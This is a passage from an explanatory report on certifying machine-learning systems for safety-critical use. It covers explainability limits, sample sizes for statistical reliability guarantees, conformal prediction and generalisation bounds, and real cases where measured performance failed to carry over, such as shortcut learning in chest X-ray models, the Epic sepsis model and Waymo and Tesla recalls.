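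In a later summary in *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude that explanations can reveal biases and other errors but cannot comprehensively answer the question "Is this AI model safe to use?" This is what one would expect from the three conditions, because a developer needs only one true clue to find a fault but needs an explanation that covers all faults to rule them out. The interviews took place before most of the mechanistic work described above, though some of the experts had hopes for it.

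### Two replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that a separate explanation has to be wrong in places, because otherwise it could replace the model. She also denied that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

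Single pixels are not meaningful in this way, so a short list of rules will not find runways. A concept bottleneck is a compromise in which one part of the model converts the image into scores for named concepts, and a simpler part calculates the answer from those scores. Suppose a detector gives an image a runway score of 6, with 3 from edge lights, 2 from painted markings and 1 from unnamed features. If the last step is simple addition, removing the edge lights concept lowers the score by exactly 3, and an outsider can confirm this.

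But the first part is still an ordinary network. If the "edge lights" concept also responds to street lamps, the label is wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Madsen and colleagues therefore set conditions for both. The concepts must be part of the real computation, the explanation must predict the effect of changing them, and the model must have been trained to handle such changes. The labels must also be accurate, and the named concepts must account for a stated share of the output.

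Their company, Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B on these principles, with more than 33,000 named concepts. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, the sacrifice for interpretability stayed small and fixed as models grew, which supports Rudin's view that it need not be large. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Understanding a concept also may not be enough to fix an error. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which used Steerling-8B, reports that mechanistic methods could not correct language model errors "despite near-perfect internal representations".

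Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, would keep the opaque model but base its certification on understanding of the model as well as its performance. They propose that regulators check explanations against known physics, watch how the explanations change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent ones as a sign of uncertainty. If a runway detector scored well on tests but its explanations repeatedly attributed its detections to the sky, a regulator would have good reason to hesitate before certifying it.

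Vinuesa and colleagues argue for the method but do not test it. They accept that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation, but they rely heavily on SHAP and related techniques, which did little better than guessing in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Better techniques would not remove the difficulty entirely. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model can predict well, and have a faithful explanation of what it relies on, yet not reach its results the way the real process does. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to refuse approval if they find a conflict with physics, but finding agreement is only a weak reason to grant it.

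### Does a simple explanation have to be wrong?

Some people think that no future method could make powerful systems explainable. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and defines an explanation as a simpler program that approximates the model. He proves that any significantly shorter explanation must differ from the model on at least one input, because an explanation that agreed on every input would itself compute the model and be shorter than the shortest program that does. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, summarises this as a choice of any two of the three.

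The essay also points out that the disagreement may be harmless. "The output is the distance from the centreline" is a simple explanation of the two-neuron network, and it is correct from −50 to 20 metres. If aircraft never stray more than 20 metres to the right of the centreline, the explanation never fails in use. An assurance case that relied on it would have to state this condition, and someone would have to monitor whether it still held.

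A more basic objection is that Rao's theorem applies only to explanations meant to reproduce every output. A regulator often needs much less. For example, the statement "the output is never less than the true distance" is simple, and it is true of the two-neuron network at every position, because the network's only error is to overstate the distance beyond 20 metres. If the danger is a late warning, this statement is all the regulator needs. The theorem does not rule it out, because the statement does not predict what the output will be at, say, 30 metres.

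Powerful systems may have safety properties that are both easy to understand and exactly true, but these properties are hard to establish for a network with millions of weights. Researchers have understood only very small networks well enough to do this, so engineers still depend mainly on testing for larger ones.

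## What does a statistical performance guarantee say, and how much testing does it take?

Engineers can count how often a system fails without knowing how it works. A statistical performance guarantee uses that count to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate in future use. The calculation is the same for a neural network as for a purchased processor.

### From a coin to a test

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it five times and gets five heads. If the coin landed tails at least half the time, the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. She can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that it lands tails less than half the time. Four heads in four tosses would not have been enough, because a fair coin produces that result about 6 per cent of the time.

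Now replace tails with failures. A system that fails in a fraction p of cases passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An engineer who wants to claim a failure rate below p with confidence 1 − α has to run enough tests to bring that probability down to α. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, p is 0.001 and α is 0.05, so the system has to pass 2,995 tests without a failure. When p is small, the number of tests needed at this confidence is close to 3 divided by p. The invented guarantee of fewer than one misplaced corner in 10,000 images for the runway detector would therefore require about 30,000 test images.

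The 95 per cent describes the test, not any particular system. If a manufacturer submitted 100 systems that each failed slightly more than once in 1,000 cases, about five would pass by luck, and the claim would be false for all five. The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the claimed maximum rate, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

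*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, gives a version of the formula that allows for failures. The engineer calculates the chance of seeing no more failures than she did, rather than the chance of seeing none. With two failures in 2,995 tests, she can claim only that the failure rate is below about 2.1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in 1,000 with two failures, she needs about 6,300 tests.

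She also has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose she plans to run 2,995 tests and pass the system if none fail, but decides that if any do fail, she will continue to 6,300 tests and accept up to two failures in total. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would have a 5 per cent chance of passing under either rule alone, but about an 8 per cent chance under the two combined, because it has two chances to pass.

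Test results from before a repair don't establish the reliability of the repaired program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from running it for a long time without failure. This is a particular problem for a learned system, because retraining can change every weight and the engineer can't point to a part that stayed the same.

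The formula holds only if the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Guarantees often fail in practice because one of these two conditions does not hold. For example, a camera recording 30 frames a second collects 30,000 images in 17 minutes, but images from a few approaches to the same runway are nearly identical, so it would be safer to count approaches rather than images.

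### The billion-hour problem

The amount of testing needed under the same formula varies widely. Kalra and Paddock compare driverless cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 1,000 cases | 2,995 cases |
| Fewer crashes than human drivers | 1.6 million miles |
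| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The fleet would need about 400 years to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, and about 96 people would die in that time. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Commercial fleets have since driven much further, but a regulator who wants the evidence before the cars enter service still has the same problem.

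The aviation target is even harder to test, because it requires three billion flight hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, and 30 times the record that Rushby credited to the whole Airbus A320 family. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, reached a similar conclusion for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

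Butler and Finelli then considered several ways to shorten the test. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 to 0.08 per cent of inputs as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

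Another way is to run the tests faster than real time, which works for a system that rarely receives inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the full run takes 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives about ten inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The remaining doubt is about the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

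A third way is to combine programs written by different teams. If two programs each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together only once in ten billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which combining programs helped, but much less than this. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

They also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record justifies for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. If the system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is one half. To conclude that its median life is a billion hours, the observer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free operation. The developer's past success does not add much. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives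 the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, far below the confidence an aircraft needs.

Nobody has tested conventional flight software to one failure in a billion hours either, but its makers can explain its design as well as present test results. For a learned system, testing alone can't replace that explanation where a single failure would be catastrophic.

Statistical testing is more practical for less critical functions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* gives an illustrative hazard analysis in which the runway detector may miss the runway on one approach in 10,000, because conventional components limit and monitor its output. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 approaches by the formula. A developer could collect these from recorded flights and simulation, if the regulator trusted the simulator.

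Littlewood and Strigini argue that the numerical limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. They reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that one limit applies to all software. If the requirement exceeds the limit, they think society should openly decide whether to accept more risk, and engineers shouldn't overstate the evidence to hide the gap.

### What earlier evidence adds

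An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer tests. Bayesian inference accounts for this with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing and is then updated with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior they guessed.

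Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor. She states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the system meets its design target", and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to RAND's example. Before any road testing, the assessor in the paper is 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and she wants to be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

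The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 per cent on cars that are barely more dangerous than human drivers, because these are the hardest to tell from safe ones. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. After 69 million miles, a car as dangerous as a human driver has a 47 per cent chance of a record without deaths, and a car 100 times safer has a 99 per cent chance. Such a record is about 2.1 times as likely for the safer car. Multiplying 9 by 2.1 gives about 19, so 69 million miles are enough, which is a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

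If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, she needs 476 million miles. A death also raises the required mileage more than it does under other methods. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the design target, because the assessor said nothing about rates below it.

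The favourable case depends mostly on the initial 90 per cent belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. The subsystem would contain no machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want. The method is still useful because the assessor has to state the belief openly, so a regulator can challenge it.

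Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses doubts about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions but not how many were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

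Producing a better log takes work because, when the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

### A margin around each answer

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts a margin of error around each answer. It works with any model. For example, if the runway detector predicts a corner's horizontal position, engineers could use the method to produce a range designed to contain the true position at least 80 per cent of the time.

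1. The engineers set aside some labelled images that played no part in training, in this case nine.
2. They run the frozen detector on these images and sort its errors by size. Suppose the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 15 pixels.
3. They add one to the number of images, multiply by the coverage they want and round up if necessary. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. They take the eighth smallest error, 9 pixels, as the margin.
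5. For every new image, they report the predicted position plus or minus 9 pixels.

This works because the new image is one of ten from the same source, so its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the original nine. This holds for any error distribution and any detector, though the margin is wide if the detector is poor.

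The guaranteed 80 per cent is an average over all images, and in some conditions the range can contain the corner much less often. For instance, if a tenth of the images are taken at dusk and the rest by day, the range might contain the corner 85 per cent of the time by day but only 35 per cent at dusk. A pilot landing at dusk would therefore be wrong to assume an 80 per cent chance that the range contains the corner.

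The guaranteed coverage is also an average over the sets of spare images that the engineers might have drawn. If they happened to draw nine easy images, the margin would be too small for every later flight. With nine images, there is a 7 per cent chance that the true coverage is below 60 per cent. With 999 images, it will usually be between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent.

Conformal prediction therefore still requires many test images when the permitted error rate is low. For a range that misses the corner on at most one image in 10,000, the engineers need at least 9,999 spare images, and with that number the margin is the largest error they saw. If they also want 95 per cent confidence that the margin from their own set of images is wide enough, they need about 30,000, by the same formula as before. The method does give them a usable statement about each answer. If they use a version whose margin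 varies with the image, a navigation system can give less weight to the camera when the range is wide.

### Why not use the training data?

All these methods need fresh labelled data. Learning theorists have also tried to derive an upper limit on a model's failure rate from its training data. They define the generalisation error as the failure rate over all possible inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs in use. This is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how far this error can exceed the error on the training data.

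Training results are weaker evidence than test results because training selects the model that best fits the training data. If someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, on average about one of them will land heads every time. Ten heads is therefore poor evidence that the best of the 1,000 coins is biased, though it would be good evidence for a coin chosen beforehand.

The simplest bound corrects for this by counting the models that training could have chosen. With N possible models and n training examples, the gap between the two error rates is, with confidence 1 − α, at most:

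√[(ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n]

A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22 million. With one million training images, the formula limits the gap to 3.3, or 330 percentage points. No failure rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound provides no information. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. For a single frozen model tested on fresh images, N is 1, and about 15,000 images would be enough for the same one-point gap.

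The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst model that training could have picked, including one that memorised every image. Real training tends to find much better models, but the number of settings does not reflect this. Newer bounds are tighter for models that still work when their weights change slightly. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea to prove an error rate below about 16 per cent for a small network that read handwritten digits. Its measured error on new digits was about 3 per cent. This was progress, but a regulator would get a better figure by testing the network on a few thousand new digits. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are still missing.

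### A certificate without access to the model

Even a tight bound is of little use if nobody has decided what failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl (April 2026), finds that the EU's AI Act and the other main frameworks require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe but set no numerical limit on failures. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the maximum failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then run a statistical test, and the system would pass if the upper bound on its failure probability was no higher than that maximum.

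The authority's choice of an acceptable failure rate has been compared to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate in return for mobility. Engineers cannot derive that rate, so the authority should set it in public before the test. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing the model's weights, which matters when a manufacturer treats them as a trade secret.

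Levy and Perl test the network with an existing tool called RoMA. It starts from one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies with small random changes, such as glare or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if necessary, transforms them to fit one better. From the fitted curve, it calculates the chance that the score for a wrong answer will cross a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

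The bell curve lets the tool estimate very small probabilities from few samples. Suppose 1,000 altered copies of an image give wrong-answer scores that average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the chance of exceeding it is one in a billion. But 1,000 copies are far too few to check that estimate. If one copy in a million has glare exactly where the pedestrian stands and this causes a wrong answer, the true rate is 1,000 times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 will contain no such copy 99.9 per cent of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow weakness of this kind could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

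The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much less demanding cases. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For typing errors in text given to a language model, the scores did not follow a bell curve, but the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth (for example, 94.44 per cent against 94.61). These results are good for measuring a rate of around 94 per cent, but they are little evidence of accuracy at one in a billion, where an error of 0.2 percentage points would be two million times the rate being measured.

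Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system. They divide the permitted failure probability among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often the car encounters it. They set out the steps but include no measurements from a braking system. They also use aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, but the test gives a probability per altered image, and a car's camera records many thousands of images in an hour.

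Levy and Perl state that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not do the calculation for this limit. At 99 per cent confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Testing that many at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. For a limit of one in 1,000, the inequality requires 2.3 million images, while the simple count of passes and failures requires about 4,600. Levy and Perl accept that the inequality is very conservative, but it is unsuitable for failure rates this low.

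The certificate also does not cover errors the network makes on unaltered images. gRoMA examines only images that the network already classifies correctly, and measures how easily small changes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A network that overlooked one pedestrian in 20 in clear images could still score well on the other 19. A regulator would have to measure that failure rate separately, by ordinary testing.

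An authority could adopt the first half of the proposal without the second. It could set a failure rate and an operational design domain, then ask for a simple test on fresh cases, with the number of tests taken from the formula. This approach could not be used for the most extreme targets, but it would not need to assume a normal distribution.

### Other proposals

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, by Jean-Guillaume Durand, Arthur Dubois and Robert Moss, comes closer to this. It also treats the network as a black box, on the grounds that designs change too fast for regulators to certify each one by examining its internal workings. But it estimates the failure probability over the whole operational design domain, including cases the network gets wrong from the start. A separate team keeps a certification set of images that the developers never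 see.

This secrecy matters because each time a developer tests another model, it gets another chance to pass by luck. If a company tested 14 models whose true failure rates were all just over 1 in 1,000, each on 2,995 fresh cases, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. A regulator therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

To save tests, Durand, Dubois and Moss use a statistical verifier that describes each landing approach by a few parameters and concentrates on the conditions where failure seems likely. It then reduces the weight of those results to match how often the conditions occur. If dusk approaches are 1 per cent of flights but half of the tests, each dusk failure gets a weight of one fiftieth. The verifier also fits a simpler model to the results and uses it to estimate failures between the tested points. This can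 greatly reduce the number of tests, but the guarantee now depends on the simpler model and on the simulator. EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network alone can have a useful guarantee, because its failures are too easy to find. They would instead guarantee the network together with a runtime monitor, which compares each new input with regions where the network has behaved well or badly and warns if the input resembles the bad ones. The guarantee would take the form "with probability above 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". They can state such a bound for one region at a time, but leave the combined figure for the whole system to future work. A monitor can make almost any network safe by rejecting nearly every input, so a regulator would have to limit rejections too.

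The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) focuses more on who will check the certificate than on its form. It argues that one-off approval is often weak oversight, because models, users and conditions change. It says regulators should have the power to make firms generate evidence about high-risk systems, since firms have little incentive to look for harm in their own products. It also calls for more statisticians within regulators, or a pool of experts that several regulators share. It proposes no failure rates or sample sizes, so it would not fill the gap that Levy and Perl identify, but a regulator without such expertise would have been unlikely to spot the problem with Hoeffding's inequality.

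The Royal Statistical Society also wants organisations to have a defined method for testing whether an updated model is as good as the old one before the update goes live. To support a guarantee of at most one failure in 1,000, each update would need another 2,995 test cases without a failure, or about 36,000 a year for a firm that updates its model every month.

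## When does good measured performance fail to carry over to use?

A performance guarantee that holds in testing can fail in everyday use. The calculation behind it assumes that the system meets the same conditions in use as in the test, that the test cases were independent and correctly labelled, that nobody has changed the system since, and that nobody is trying to make it fail. If any of these assumptions is false, the formula still produces a figure, and a reader cannot tell from the figure alone that anything is wrong.

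### The same conditions

Suppose a car's camera system misreads 0.5 per cent of scenes in clear weather and 10 per cent in fog. If 5 per cent of the test scenes are foggy, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.975 per cent, and the maker can truthfully claim a rate below 1 per cent. In a coastal town where 30 per cent of scenes are foggy, the rate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.35 per cent. The rate is higher only because more of the scenes are foggy. Engineers call this kind of difference between test cases and cases in use a distribution shift.

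If an engineer recorded the errors separately for each kind of weather, she can calculate the error rate for a new mix of weather without another test. She can't if she kept only the overall rate, or if the new mix includes fog and none of the test scenes did.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a similar problem. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies only on cameras, and one of its functions is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the function failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. Nine crashes among roughly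 2.4 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, especially as NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. In July, NHTSA used *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to ask Tesla for separate figures on how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

Conditions can also change around a system that stays in one place. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with alerts three weeks after. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left sicker patients on the wards, but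 the total number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many. The study did not measure how many alerts were right, so the model's accuracy may have changed less than its output.

### Who gets the errors

Even when conditions stay the same, a good average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. If a system is right 94 per cent of the time for four-fifths of its users and 74 per cent of the time for the rest, its average is 90 per cent. The smaller group's error rate is more than four times as high as the larger group's. A regulator can look for such groups by testing each one separately, but each needs a full set of tests. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each of 20 groups would take about 60,000 failure-free cases, compared with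 2,995 for a single group.

A user would rather have a guarantee about her own case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why methods that make no assumptions about the distribution of the data, such as conformal prediction, cannot give her one. In the paper's example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95 per cent of patients on average. To guarantee 95 per cent for each individual, the method would have to give ranges of infinite width. Almost no two patients match in every detail, so the data can never rule out that patients with one particular combination of age, history and symptoms respond differently to the drug.

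A weaker promise would be that the ranges are right 95 per cent of the time for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to keep it is to widen the ranges until they are right 99.5 per cent of the time overall. Even if all the errors fall on one tenth of patients, the ranges are still right 95 per cent of the time for that tenth. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The ranges can be narrower if the promise covers only certain kinds of group, such as patients who resemble one another, so a regulator has to decide in advance which groups matter.

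### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not everywhere else. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because engineers usually take test cases from the same source as the training data.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A network can score well by detecting the tube, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that high scores alone do not show whether the network has learned anything clinically relevant. Such a network would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tests for this by sorting patients into four equal groups, according to whether they have the disease and whether they have a drain, and reporting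 accuracy for the worst group. This works only if someone already suspects the drain, so the study also uses an AI agent to search the network's internal features for cues that are not evidence of disease.

Other shortcuts are harder to see than a tube. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

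The gap probably arose because 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861, and another network could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To test this explanation, the team built some training sets with equal rates of pneumonia at the two hospitals and others with a tenfold difference. The tenfold difference improved the score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is uncertain, but the experiment makes the explanation fairly convincing.

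*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained models the way several published ones had been trained, using X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. At new hospitals, these models lost half of their predictive performance. Saliency maps often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Because saliency maps can mislead, the researchers also swapped the markers between positive and negative images. This changed the models' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

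The usual safeguard is external validation, testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. This often reveals a problem. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports that a network for detecting tuberculosis performed almost perfectly on held-out images from its own source but much worse on two outside collections. Changing the network design may not help, since *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the model.

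But external validation can miss a shortcut that works at both the original and the new hospitals. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained could recognise a patient's sex at both. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could gain accuracy from sex alone, and this would raise its score on the external test too.

### Independent cases

Near-identical images from one landing approach are not independent cases. If 2,995 runway images came from only 100 approaches, and the detector got each approach either entirely right or entirely wrong, a test without failures would support a failure rate below 3 per cent, whereas 2,995 independent images would support one below 0.1 per cent.

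Copies of one system also tend to fail together. On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. California had already taken the company's cars off its freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A human driver who misreads a lane closure causes a local problem, but if the fault is in shared software, a new style of lane closure could cause errors in every car that meets it.

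For the same reason, agreement between several AI systems is weak evidence that they are right. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight versions of a set-up using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. Each version matched the human labels about 70 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all eight would have been wrong together on less than one question. Instead, all eight gave the same label, different from the human one, on 191 questions. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

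### Correct labels

A test compares a system's answers with labels, so the result is only as good as the labels. One well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, for which the hospital-records software company Epic Systems reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about 12 per cent of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

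Singh attributes the gap mainly to the labels. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but an alert is meant to reach them before then. In the terms used for the smoke alarm, the model failed validation but passed verification, since Epic's analysis was, according to Singh, not wrong by its own definition.

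*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the model was a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with a fixed weight for each, not a neural network. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Anyone who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs would have had a reason to doubt the reported accuracy before testing the model on patients.

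Epic released a second version in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the second version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the measured performance carried over quite well. However, the right alert threshold differed between health systems. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one needed to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Hospitals that copied each other's settings could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

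### An unchanged system

A guarantee applies to the version that engineers tested. In 2025, Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software update to stop the cars from giving other vehicles' progress priority over waiting for the bus, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

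On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past, according to the US accident investigator's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Those incidents accumulated over almost a year, so the update may have reduced the rate, but it did not remove the problem. A good crash record would not have revealed the problem, because Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

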